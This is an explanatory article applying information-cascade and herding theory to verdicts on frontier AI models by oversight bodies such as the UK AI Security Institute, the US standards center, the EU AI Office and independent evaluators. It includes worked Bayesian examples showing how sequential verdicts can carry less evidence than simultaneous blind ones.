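# Sequential versus simultaneous verdicts by AI safety oversight bodies

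## The bodies that judge frontier models and the terms needed

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, often let outside organisations test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. An oversight body is any institute, regulator or independent evaluator that judges whether such a model is safe enough, and its verdict is the judgment it announces. When several bodies judge the same model, their verdicts are sequential if each body sees the earlier ones, and simultaneous if every body settles its verdict before seeing any of the others. A body that knows what others have concluded may give its own tests less weight, so several matching verdicts can rest on much less evidence than they seem to.

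Suppose three national institutes have announced that a new model is safe enough. A fourth then finds that, in one of its own tests, the model completed most of a simulated attack on a power company's network. Its staff know that tests can give wrong results and that three competent teams reported no serious problem, so they could reasonably attribute their result to chance and pass the model. But the third institute may have reasoned the same way about the first two. In that case its pass added little evidence, and the public counts four passes without hearing of the bad result.

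### Who the bodies are and what they can stop

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, can report on a model but cannot block it. It describes itself as a research organisation within a government department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the UK's framework. The committee added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ.

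This may change. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had tabled a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms. The bill was not yet law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

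A body without legal powers can still change what a company releases. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that the released model no longer had them.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but it lists no power to stop a release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),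 an Associated Press story, reports that the center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and no permanent director. The center has also stopped publishing its research.

The United States has other channels for testing besides CAISSI. CEPA describes a classified benchmarking process that began in June 2026. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

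The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers of the group. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it. Article 93 lets it require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, so the power to block works mainly on models already on the market.

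Independent evaluators have the least formal power. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, specialises in testing whether a model could replicate itself autonomously, and Apollo Research in London tests for deception and scheming. Neither can block a release, and both need a developer's consent to see an unreleased model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such work is almost always done under confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, which also set what the evaluator may publish.

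The number of possible judges is growing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in 2024 with ten members, including Japan, Singapore, Canada and Kenya. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes.

Apart from the AI Office, these bodies affect a release only by influencing what companies, governments and the public believe. A verdict is worth as much as the evidence behind it. Few real verdicts are as clear-cut as the "pass" (safe enough) and "flag" (dangerous) of the worked examples. Brundage and colleagues observe that the criteria for passing or failing a model are often implicit and that organisations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability. A detailed public report also gives a later body much more to work with than one word would, because its staff can judge the quality of the results themselves.

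### Weighing one bad result against three passes

A body's private evidence is what it has learned from its own testing and has not shown to the others. Economists call this a signal. The accuracy of that evidence is the probability that it correctly indicates whether the model is dangerous. The prior probability is the probability, before any testing, that the model is dangerous, based on information such as how earlier models behaved.

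The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence should move that probability. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe, or the reverse. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is simplest when written in odds:

odds of danger after the evidence = odds of danger before × likelihood ratio

This example assumes a 50% prior probability that the model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 1, and an accuracy of 70% for every institute. A worrying result is then 70% likely if the model is dangerous and 30% likely if it is safe. It therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3, its likelihood ratio. A reassuring result multiplies them by 3/7.

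If the first three institutes work in parallel, run independent tests and fix their verdicts without seeing each other's, each pass stands for one reassuring result. Together, the three passes bring the odds of danger to (3/7)³, or 27 to 343, a probability of about 7%. This probability, based on the verdicts announced so far, is called the public belief. The fourth institute multiplies the odds by 7/3 to account for its own bad result and gets 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%.

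Whether an institute should flag a model with a 16% chance of being dangerous depends on how bad it considers a missed danger compared with a false alarm. If it considers them equally bad, it should flag only above 50%, so it should pass this model even though its own test indicated danger. If it considers a missed danger nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10% and it should flag the model.

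Suppose instead that the three institutes announced in turn, and that the second and third merely repeated the first verdict. The three passes then contain only one reassuring result, which the fourth institute's worrying result cancels exactly (3/7 × 7/3 = 1), so the probability of danger returns to 50%. An outsider sees the same three announcements in both cases, and the probability is 50% rather than 16% only because the institutes reached their verdicts differently.

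Real tests are seldom as symmetrical as this. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluations often miss failures, and that the worst behaviour found gives only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. A bad result may therefore be stronger evidence than a clean one. If a test catches 60% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of danger, while a pass has a ratio of only about 2.4 in favour of safety. One flag then almost cancels three independent passes, leaving a 47% probability of danger if the prior was 50%. So a simple count of verdicts can mislead even when the bodies reach them independently.

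### Why agreeing verdicts may not be independent

When four oversight bodies all pass a model, the most reassuring explanation is that they tested it independently and it is safe. Four other processes can produce the same announcements.

In an information cascade, a body's best verdict is the same whatever its private evidence. The fourth institute is in a cascade if the first three worked in parallel and it weighs both kinds of mistake equally. It puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 16% after a bad result and about 3% after a good one, and it announces a pass either way. A fifth body therefore learns nothing from that pass. A cascade can form even when every body is diligent and honest and makes the best use of what it knows.

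Herding is the broader term, for agreement among successive verdicts that arises because later judges respond to earlier ones. It can occur without a cascade. For example, a body might overlook one bad result because others have passed the model, but flag the model after two. Its verdict still depends on its own tests, though less than it would have without the earlier verdicts, and later bodies can still learn something from it. Records of verdicts alone rarely distinguish this weaker herding from a full cascade, because the difference is what a body would have announced if its tests had come out the other way.

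Bodies may also agree because they all saw the same evidence. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into developing the methods, collecting the evidence and judging it, and bodies can share any of these stages. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. Bodies that use the same software may still run different tests. But if four bodies run the same flawed test, four passes may provide little more evidence than one, even if the bodies never communicate.

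Bodies can also agree because they want to protect their reputations. A body that does this passes a model it believes is dangerous, because being wrong alone would hurt its reputation more than being wrong with others. In a cascade, by contrast, a body's verdict matches what it believes.

Outside pressure can have a similar effect even when the bodies don't look at each other's verdicts. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. In the United States, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, and critics fear that this could mute the center's findings, according to ABC News.

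The remedy usually proposed for cascades and herding is a blind first stage, in which bodies assess in parallel and record their verdicts without seeing each other's results. Pooling is the later step of combining either the recorded verdicts or the evidence behind them. Pooling the evidence keeps more information, because four one-word verdicts do not show that one body's result was overwhelming and another's marginal, or that all four relied on the same test. A blind stage cannot correct a flaw that all the tests share. It should weaken the influence of reputation but perhaps not remove it, since a body may guess what the others will conclude and conform to that.

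### Access, testing and announcement

Bodies may finish testing a model and announce their verdicts in a different order from the one in which they received it. Institute A might get access on Monday and Institute B on Thursday, yet B might finish and announce first. B's verdict could then influence A's. A cascade can start only if a body can see or infer an earlier verdict.

In the autumn 2026 dispute over access, the White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI was evaluating the latest models by 12 October. Whether the US agencies' earlier start could have influenced AISI's verdict depends on what AISI knew of their conclusions.

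Without a public announcement, a body can still learn of another's verdict privately or infer it from events. AISI lists sharing findings with allies among its activities, so governments may share verdicts privately. If a company releases a model unchanged after a review, others may infer that the reviewers found nothing serious. That inference is weak when the reviewers had no power to stop the release, as with CAISSI, and would be stronger if they had.

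Late access can also matter indirectly. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days. A body that starts late but must finish by the same release date is likely to have less accurate evidence, which gives it more reason to follow a verdict it has seen. The developer may also have changed the model in the meantime. If it fixed a weakness that the first body found, that body's flag and the next body's pass may both be correct.

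No published study appears to have measured cascades among AI oversight bodies directly. Such a study would need a record of each body's private evidence from before it saw the others' verdicts, which is hard to obtain because contracts are confidential and reporting is sparse. The case for or against blind assessment therefore rests on economic theory and on evidence from other settings. In laboratory experiments, researchers hand out the private evidence themselves, so they can see when a participant sets it aside. The US Food and Drug Administration changed its advisory committees from sequential to simultaneous voting, so votes before and after the change can be compared. Breast-screening programmes have records of second readers who did or did not know the first reader's opinion, and these readings can be checked against later cancer diagnoses. Regulators' successive decisions on vaccines,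 aircraft and chatbots involve institutions more like AI oversight bodies, but outsiders seldom know what each regulator privately thought. The short testing record of frontier models since 2024 is the most direct evidence of who could have seen whose verdict.

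## How a cascade of verdicts starts in theory

In 1992, economists published two independent papers explaining how cascades start. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) begins with a hundred people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person has also received one private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A.

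The second person can tell from this that the first person's tip favoured A. That tip cancels her own tip for B, so she goes to A as well, because A was slightly favoured from the start. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred end up at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third person and everyone after would have gone to B. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the people behind her a "herd externality".

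### The two models of 1992

Banerjee's formal model has a whole line of options, of which exactly one is right. Each person has a signal with probability α, and a signal is true with probability β. A false signal points to a random spot on the line. People choose in a fixed order and see the earlier choices, but not whether a signal lay behind them. Someone without a signal copies an earlier choice, so a second person at the same spot may have confirmed the first choice or may have known nothing. Banerjee proves that a third person whose own signal points elsewhere should join the first two anyway. The probability that nobody ever finds the right option, however many people take part, is

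(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

If half the people have a signal and half the signals are true, this comes to one in three.

The other paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), is closer to a choice between pass and flag. It uses its own submission to journals as an example. A referee cannot judge an article's quality perfectly, so one who learns that another journal has rejected it should lean towards rejection. A third referee, who knows of two rejections, should lean further that way.

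In the simplest model, judges decide one at a time, in an order that everyone knows. Each judge has one piece of private evidence and sees the earlier decisions, but not the evidence behind them. The judges' evidence is equally accurate, and their errors are independent. The two possible states of the world are equally likely at the start, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Every judge applies Bayes' rule and knows that the others do too.

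Each judge also cares only about getting their own decision right. This assumption fits an institute that answers to its own government, but not a panel whose members vote on a joint decision. *Keep Ballots Secret* (Rhim and Goyal, 2012) analyses the panel case.

Oversight bodies also depart from the models' other assumptions. Shared testing software can make their errors coincide, but a later body can learn more from published reports than from a verdict alone. A body may also be able to wait for others to go first, which the judges in both models cannot do.

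### Five bodies judge one model

Suppose that five bodies judge a frontier model in turn. The model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each body's private evidence is right 70% of the time. Each body considers a false alarm as bad as a missed danger, so it flags the model if it puts the probability of danger above 50%. At exactly 50%, it follows its own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, uses the same rule for ties.

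Body 1 has only its own result to go on. It passes the model if the result is reassuring, which lowers the probability of danger to 30%, and flags the model if the result is worrying, which raises the probability to 70%. Anyone who sees the verdict can therefore work out the result.

Suppose Body 1 passes. If Body 2 also gets a reassuring result, it passes too. If it gets a worrying one, the two results cancel, the probability returns to 50%, and Body 2 follows its own evidence and flags. So Body 2's verdict reveals its result as well.

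If Bodies 1 and 2 have both passed the model, Body 3 knows that both got reassuring results. Those results bring the odds of danger to (3/7)², or 9 to 49, a probability of 15.5%. A worrying result of its own would multiply those odds by 7/3 and raise the probability only to 30%. One bad result cannot outweigh two good ones of the same quality, so Body 3 is in a cascade and passes the model whatever it finds.

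Body 4 can follow this reasoning, so it learns nothing from Body 3's pass. It faces the same public belief of 15.5% and makes the same choice, as does Body 5.

| Body | Verdicts it has seen | Public belief | After a worrying result | After a reassuring result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 50% | 70% | 30% | follows own evidence |
| 2 | one pass | 30% | 50% | 15.5% | follows own evidence |
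| 3 | two passes | 15.5% | 30% | 7.3% | pass either way |
| 4 | three passes | 15.5% | 30% | 7.3% | pass either way |
| 5 | four passes | 15.5% | 30% | 7.3% | pass either way |

Two flags at the start lead to a cascade of flags in the same way. If the first two bodies disagree, their results cancel and Body 3 is in the same position as Body 1. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one verdict has been given two more times than the other. The chance that one has started by the time Body 5 decides is 82%, and on average only about three of the five verdicts depend on the body's own tests.

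The order of the results can matter more than their balance. If the first two bodies get reassuring results and the other three get worrying ones, all five pass the model, even though most of the evidence pointed to danger. If the three worrying results come first, all five flag it.

### What five matching verdicts are worth

Unanimous verdicts are much more common when bodies decide in sequence than when they decide without seeing each other's verdicts. In a sequence, all five verdicts match whenever the first two results match, which happens 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). When the bodies can't see each other's verdicts, all five verdicts match only if all five results match, which happens 17% of the time (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵).

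Five matching sequential verdicts are also much weaker evidence than five independent ones. They rest on two results, which justify 84.5% confidence that the verdict is right. An outsider who mistook them for independent verdicts would be 98.6% confident. If all five verdicts were passes, the outsider would put the chance that the model is dangerous at 1.4%, when it is really 15.5%, about eleven times as high.

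| Final count | How often, in sequence | How often, blind | Justified confidence in the majority, in sequence | Justified confidence in the majority, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 58% | 17% | 84.5% | 98.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 24% | 39% | 84.5% | 92.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 18% | 44% | 70% | 70% |

A three-to-two split deserves the same confidence whether the verdicts are sequential or simultaneous. This is because a sequence can produce that split only if no cascade starts before the last verdict, which means all five bodies used their own evidence.

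The loss of accuracy is much smaller. The fifth sequential verdict is right 81.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a majority of five blind verdicts. The majority of the sequential verdicts always matches the fifth, so using it instead changes nothing. The two methods give different answers only when the first two results agree and the last three all contradict them. The blind majority is right and the sequence wrong in 3.1% of all cases, and the reverse is true in 1.3%.

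With nine bodies, the accuracy gap grows to six points, with the last sequential verdict at 84.0% and the blind majority at 90.1%. As more bodies join, the blind majority approaches 100% accuracy, while the sequential verdicts never exceed 84.5%. Treating sequential verdicts as independent causes overconfidence that is large from the start. After nine matching verdicts, someone who made this mistake would be 99.95% sure when only 84.5% confidence is justified.

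In this example, the main harm with only a few bodies is false confidence. The verdicts are nearly as good as blind ones, but a government or company that counts five of them may take a risk it would refuse if it knew they rested on only two test results.

Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior* that rational people do not become more convinced as a herd grows, because they know that the later choices carry no information. But observers can reason this way about verdicts only if they know that the verdicts came in sequence and that each body had seen the earlier ones. Outsiders may not know this if the bodies shared their verdicts privately.

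Unanimity is itself evidence that the bodies worked in sequence. Suppose an outsider thinks five bodies are equally likely to have worked blind or in sequence, and then sees five matching verdicts. Unanimity is 3.4 times as likely in a sequence, so the outsider should now put the probability of a sequence at 77%. The outsider can then justifiably be about 88% confident in the verdict, which is much closer to the confidence justified by a known sequence than to that justified by blind work.

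### How a body settles a tie

These results depend heavily on what Body 2 does when its result contradicts Body 1's verdict. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a judge in this position tosses a coin. Body 2 then agrees with Body 1 more often, but its agreement is weaker evidence, because its pass may come from either a reassuring result or a coin toss. Two passes leave a 24.7% probability of danger instead of 15.5%. A worrying result would raise Body 3's estimate only to 43%, so Body 3 would still pass the model.

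If bodies toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, instead of following their own results, the first two verdicts match 79% of the time rather than 58%, so cascades start sooner and on weaker evidence. In a long sequence, 24.7% of cascades then settle on the wrong verdict, up from 15.5%. The fifth verdict is right only 75.1% of the time, almost nine points below the blind majority. A short sequence therefore loses little accuracy only if bodies follow their own results when the evidence is balanced.

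If a tied body always deferred to the body before it, the outcome would be worse still. Body 2 would copy Body 1 every time, all the verdicts would rest on a single result, and 30% of cascades would be wrong. Banerjee chose rules for ties to keep herding to a minimum, and he notes that under other rules almost everybody could end up following the first person.

A judge who is slightly overconfident in her own evidence therefore helps those who decide later. In an earlier draft of the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a second judge who overrates her evidence in this way, while the others know how accurate it is. She never tosses a coin to break a tie, so her decision always reveals her evidence, and every later decision improves on average. An institute known for trusting its own tests could have the same effect.

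### Why cascades are hard to avoid but easy to break

Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that cascades don't depend on the numbers in the example. In their general model, evidence can take any finite number of values, as long as none is conclusive, and the probability of a cascade approaches one as the number of judges grows. If judges kept using their own evidence, later judges could eventually infer the truth almost perfectly from the record of decisions. A late judge's own evidence would then add next to nothing, so the judge would ignore it and a cascade would begin. The proof assumes that judges have a limited choice of verdicts and that the strength of any one judge's evidence is limited. When bodies can give graded verdicts or may find overwhelming evidence, later bodies can keep using their own results.

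Cascades also start early. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate in the survey that, on average, fewer than four judges act on their private evidence before a cascade starts, even if that evidence is barely better than guesswork. With better evidence, cascades start sooner but are more often right.

Because a cascade rests on little evidence, a small amount of new public evidence can end it. Suppose Body 3 passes the model but publishes its worrying result. The public estimate of the probability of danger rises from 15.5% to 30%. If Body 4 then also gets a worrying result, its own estimate reaches 50% and it flags the model. The disclosure would have the same effect after fifty passes, because the later passes added no evidence. After five independent passes, by contrast, one published worrying result would raise the probability of danger only from 1.4% to 3.3%, and no body would have reason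 to change its verdict.

Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest tonsillectomy as a real example of a cascade. For decades doctors removed the tonsils of millions of children without controlled studies to support the practice. In 1938 some regions of England had half the national rate and others three times as much, and the only explanation investigators could find was a difference in medical opinion. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since nobody recorded what each doctor would have decided alone.

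Most versions of the theory assume that judges get private evidence without effort or expense. If gathering it takes effort or money, Bikhchandani and colleagues expect judges to do so only until a cascade starts, and then to imitate earlier verdicts. Evaluating a frontier model takes staff and computing power, so a body that expects to pass the model whatever it finds has little reason to test thoroughly. It would then have no unused test results to publish later, and the cascade would be harder to break.

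### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

Most oversight bodies would probably consider it worse to pass a dangerous model than to flag a safe one. If a body considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold for flagging a model is a 10% probability of danger. When the probability of danger is q, the expected loss is 9q from passing the model and 1 − q from flagging it, so flagging has the lower expected loss when q is above 10%.

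Doctors use the same rule. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a doctor who orders a biopsy when the risk of serious cancer is above 10%. This doctor implicitly treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, because a risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

Seo, Raman and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades*, state the rule in a form that makes the effect of earlier verdicts easy to see. A body should flag a model if the likelihood ratio of its own evidence, in favour of danger, is higher than this bar:

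(cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed danger) × (probability of safety / probability of danger)

Each body uses the probabilities implied by the earlier verdicts. An informative flag reduces the evidence the next body needs to raise a flag of its own, and an informative pass increases it. A cascade begins when the earlier verdicts would lead a body to flag even if its own result were reassuring, or to pass even if its own result were worrying.

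Suppose the prior probability of danger is 20% and each body's evidence is 80% accurate. A worrying result then has a likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8/0.2), and a reassuring result has one of 0.25.

| Verdicts so far | Probability of danger | Bar for flagging | What the next body does |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 0.44 | follows own evidence |
| one flag | 50% | 0.11 | flags either way |
| one pass | 5.9% | 1.8 | follows own evidence |
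| two passes | 1.5% | 7.1 | passes either way |

If Body 1 flags the model, a reassuring result would lower Body 2's estimate of the probability of danger only to 20%, still above its 10% threshold, so one flag is enough to start a cascade of flags. A cascade of passes takes two passes to start. After one pass, a worrying result would raise Body 2's estimate from 5.9% back to 20%, and it would flag the model. After two, a worrying result raises Body 3's estimate only to 5.9%, so it passes the model whatever it finds.

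The relative severity of the two mistakes determines which kind of cascade starts more easily. If the prior and accuracy stayed the same but the mistakes were equally bad, a single pass would start a cascade of passes, while a cascade of flags would need three flags. If a missed danger were four times as bad as a false alarm, either kind would need two matching verdicts. If it were more than sixteen times as bad, even Body 1 would flag the model whatever its tests showed, because a reassuring result could not bring the probability of danger below the threshold.

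This caution makes unanimous flags very weak evidence. In the example with a ratio of nine to one, five flags in sequence rest on one worrying result and imply a 50% probability of danger, compared with 99.6% for five independent flags. The bodies can reasonably flag at 50%, given how bad they consider a missed danger. But if the other four had all found reassuring results, the five results together would put the probability of danger at only 0.4%, and the sequence of verdicts would never reveal this.

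Here, deciding in sequence also makes the verdicts worse overall. The fifth body flags 23.7% of safe models, while a majority of five blind bodies would flag 5.8%. The fifth body misses slightly fewer dangerous models, 5.2% instead of 5.8%. But even if missing one dangerous model counts as much as nine false alarms, the expected loss from mistakes is almost twice as high in the sequence.

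## When later bodies keep using their own evidence, in theory

Whether a cascade starts depends on details that the simple models hold fixed, such as how much information a verdict can contain, how strong one body's evidence can be and who goes first. The examples below change these details one at a time. Unless stated otherwise, they keep the other assumptions of the five-body example, including its 70% accuracy.

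### Verdicts that come in grades

After two passes, the third body passes the model whatever it finds, so the fourth body can't tell from that verdict what the third found. It could tell if the third body instead published its estimate of the probability of danger, which would be 30% after a worrying result and 7.3% after a reassuring one. In 1993 the economist In Ho Lee proved more generally, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain, that wrong cascades can always arise when judges choose from a list of separate options, but that judges eventually learn the truth if they choose from a continuous scale and every change in belief changes their choice.

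Published estimates would help if the first two bodies got reassuring results and the other three got worrying ones. With one-word verdicts, all five bodies would pass the model. If they published estimates instead, these would be 30%, 15.5%, 30%, 50% and 70%, in order, and the last two bodies would flag the model.

A scale with only a few grades can work better or worse than pass and flag. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider evenly spaced grades from 0 to 100%, where each judge picks the grade closest to its own estimate. With three grades (0, 50% and 100%), the first body's estimate is either 30% or 70%, and the closest grade is 50% in both cases. Each body therefore announces 50%, and the bodies learn nothing from each other's grades. With five grades, the first body announces 25% or 75%, which reveals its result. A cascade then starts only when one kind of result outnumbers the other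 by four, instead of two with pass and flag, and it is wrong 3.3% of the time instead of 15.5%.

If the tests are 51% accurate, 49 grades are no better than three. One result moves the estimate by one percentage point, while neighbouring grades are about two points apart. A risk scale for frontier models would therefore need grades narrow enough for one body's test results to change its grade.

Even a continuous scale doesn't prevent herding if nobody cares about small differences on it. Banerjee's judges choose from a continuous line and still herd, because they get no reward for a near miss. Similarly, if governments only ask whether a risk estimate is below 20%, a body that believes the risk is 15% loses nothing by repeating an earlier body's figure of 5%.

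Bodies could also share a little evidence privately. In *Social Learning with Questions*, Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian (2018) keep the one-word verdicts but let each judge ask the previous one a single yes-or-no question. They prove that later judges then become almost certain to decide correctly. During a run of passes, the bodies would use their questions to track whether a set number of reassuring results had occurred in a row. Such a streak is less likely if the model is dangerous, so its absence counts as evidence of danger and can eventually lead a body to flag. But the scheme requires bodies to answer truthfully, and to ask and relay information even when it cannot affect their own verdicts.

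### Evidence strong enough to overturn earlier verdicts

One-word verdicts can be enough if a body's tests sometimes produce very strong evidence. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, call evidence bounded if there is a limit to how far one body's result can move the odds, and unbounded if there is always some chance of a result, in either direction, strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier verdicts. A long line of bodies is certain to learn the truth only if the evidence is unbounded.

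When evidence is bounded, the public belief can reach a point where no single result could change the next verdict. This never happens with unbounded evidence, so later bodies can infer from each new pass that the body that issued it found nothing strong enough to justify a flag.

Some types of bounded evidence never produce a full cascade. A sufficiently extreme result could still change any body's verdict, but as the run of passes grows, each new pass reveals so little that the public belief never reaches the truth. Economists call this a limit cascade. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Information Cascades* points out that learning fails here just as it does in a full cascade.

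Evidence about frontier models is probably lopsided. A body might prove that a model is dangerous, for example by getting it to carry out a complete attack on a realistic network, but no test can prove that a model is safe. A body that might find proof of danger can always end a run of passes.

Suppose two bodies have passed a model, leaving a 15.5% probability of danger, and each later body has a 10% chance of finding decisive proof if the model is dangerous. The later bodies still disregard an ordinary worrying result, but each further pass multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9. Three more passes reduce the probability of danger only to 11.8%, and twenty reduce it to 2.2%. A dangerous model would get past three such bodies 73% of the time and past all twenty 12% of the time. This learning is too slow to help much when only a handful of bodies judge each model. A mistaken run of flags could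 last forever, because no result would be decisive enough to end it.

In practice it may be impossible to tell whether evidence is bounded. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that no data can distinguish a test that gives overwhelming evidence extremely rarely from one that never does. They add that very slow learning can look exactly like no learning at all.

Smith and Sørensen also allow judges to want different things, which can keep later bodies using their own evidence. After two bodies have passed a model, a third that considers both mistakes equally bad ignores its own result, but one that considers a missed danger four times as bad as a false alarm flags any model with more than a 20% probability of danger. A worrying result would raise its estimate from 15.5% to 30%, so it would flag the model. If other bodies know how cautious it is, they can work out its result from its verdict.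 After a flag, the next body would start from 30% and use its own evidence too. A mix of cautious and less cautious bodies can therefore reveal more than bodies that all apply the same threshold.

But differences between judges can also block learning. Smith and Sørensen found that judges may keep splitting between two options forever while observers learn nothing from the record of their choices. This can happen when some judges choose an option for the same reason that others avoid it, and observers don't know which judges are which. Oversight bodies should avoid this problem as long as they all want to flag dangerous models, because dangerous models will always be flagged more often than safe ones.

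### What can reverse a run of passes

A body with better tests can break a run of passes just as a published test result can, even if it announces only its verdict. Two passes leave odds of 49 to 9 that the model is safe. A worrying result outweighs them only if its likelihood ratio is above 5.4, which means an accuracy above 84.5%. If a third body with 90% accuracy gets a worrying result, it puts the probability of danger at 62% and flags the model. The next body then follows its own result, even if its accuracy is only 70%.

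A lone flag after several passes can therefore deserve more weight than all the passes combined. Suppose outsiders don't know whether the third body's accuracy is 70% or 90%. At 70%, it would have passed the model whatever its own tests found, so outsiders can infer from a flag that its accuracy is 90% and that its tests found something worrying. Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate this with a local who avoids a restaurant that two tourists have chosen, a case where simply counting verdicts would favor the tourists.

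Publishing evidence regularly can correct even very long sequences. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) model 1,000 judges whose private evidence is 75% accurate. With no public evidence, the sequence ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one equally accurate result becomes public along the way, and to 98% with ten.

A cascade can also end because the model may have changed. If a developer updates its model after two passes, the old verdicts may no longer apply. That possibility can make the next body rely on its own tests, even if the update changed nothing important. In one example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, a 10% chance of a fresh start is enough. In the five-body example, the chance would have to be at least 42%, so a minor update would probably leave the cascade intact.

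### When one body has better tests than the others

Suppose three bodies judge a model, one with 90% accuracy and two with 70% accuracy. If the most accurate body goes first and passes the model, the public belief that the model is unsafe falls to 10%. A worrying result would raise the second body's estimate only to 21%, so it passes the model whatever it finds, and so does the third.

If the strongest body goes last, all three bodies use their own evidence. The second body follows its own result because, at worst, that result cancels the first body's. The third follows its own because its likelihood ratio of 9 outweighs the other two bodies' combined ratio of 5.4.

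| Accuracy, in order of announcement | Bodies that use their own evidence | Accuracy of the final verdict | Justified confidence in the final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 70% | first only | 90% | always 90% |
| 70%, 90%, 70% | first and second | 90% | 95% if the first two agree, 79% if they disagree |
| 70%, 70%, 90% | all three | 90% | 98% if all agree, 90% if the first two disagree, 62% if the last contradicts both |

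The final verdict is equally accurate in every order because it always matches the strongest body's result. Even someone who could see all three results should follow the strongest body, since the other two together can't outweigh it.

But the order changes the public record. When the strongest body goes last, all three agree 45% of the time, and their shared verdict is then 98% likely to be right. In another 13% of cases the strongest contradicts both of the others, so outsiders can see that the question is still nearly open. When the strongest goes first, outsiders see three matching verdicts every time and can't tell which cases are nearly open. A government that would accept no more than a 5% risk could approve a model after three passes with the strongest body last, when the risk is 2%. With the strongest body first, the risk after three passes would still be 10%.

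When the accuracies are closer together, the order affects the final verdict too. Suppose the first of five bodies has an accuracy of 71% and the others 70%. The second body no longer faces a tie when its result contradicts the first verdict, so it follows that verdict, and so do all the later bodies. The fifth verdict is then right only 71% of the time. If the first body's accuracy were 69%, the second would trust its own result, and the fifth verdict would be right about 80% of the time.

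A developer's own test results could have the same effect as a slightly stronger first body. If the developer publishes a result with 71% accuracy before any body announces, all five bodies will base their verdicts on it. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove more generally that weak public evidence can do harm if it comes before the first decision. But once a cascade has started, new public evidence can only help, because the verdicts no longer add any information.

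Some courts have their most senior judges vote last for this reason. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992), judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior, and US Navy courts still use a similar order. They suggest ordering decision-makers from least to most accurate, but note that such an order is unlikely to arise by itself.

### Followers who count the same evidence twice

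So far, every body has known that later verdicts may partly repeat earlier ones. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, ask what happens if judges overlook this. A naive judge treats each earlier decision as if it reflected only that judge's private evidence. The third judge then counts the first judge's evidence twice, once from the first decision and again from the second, which already took it into account. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times.

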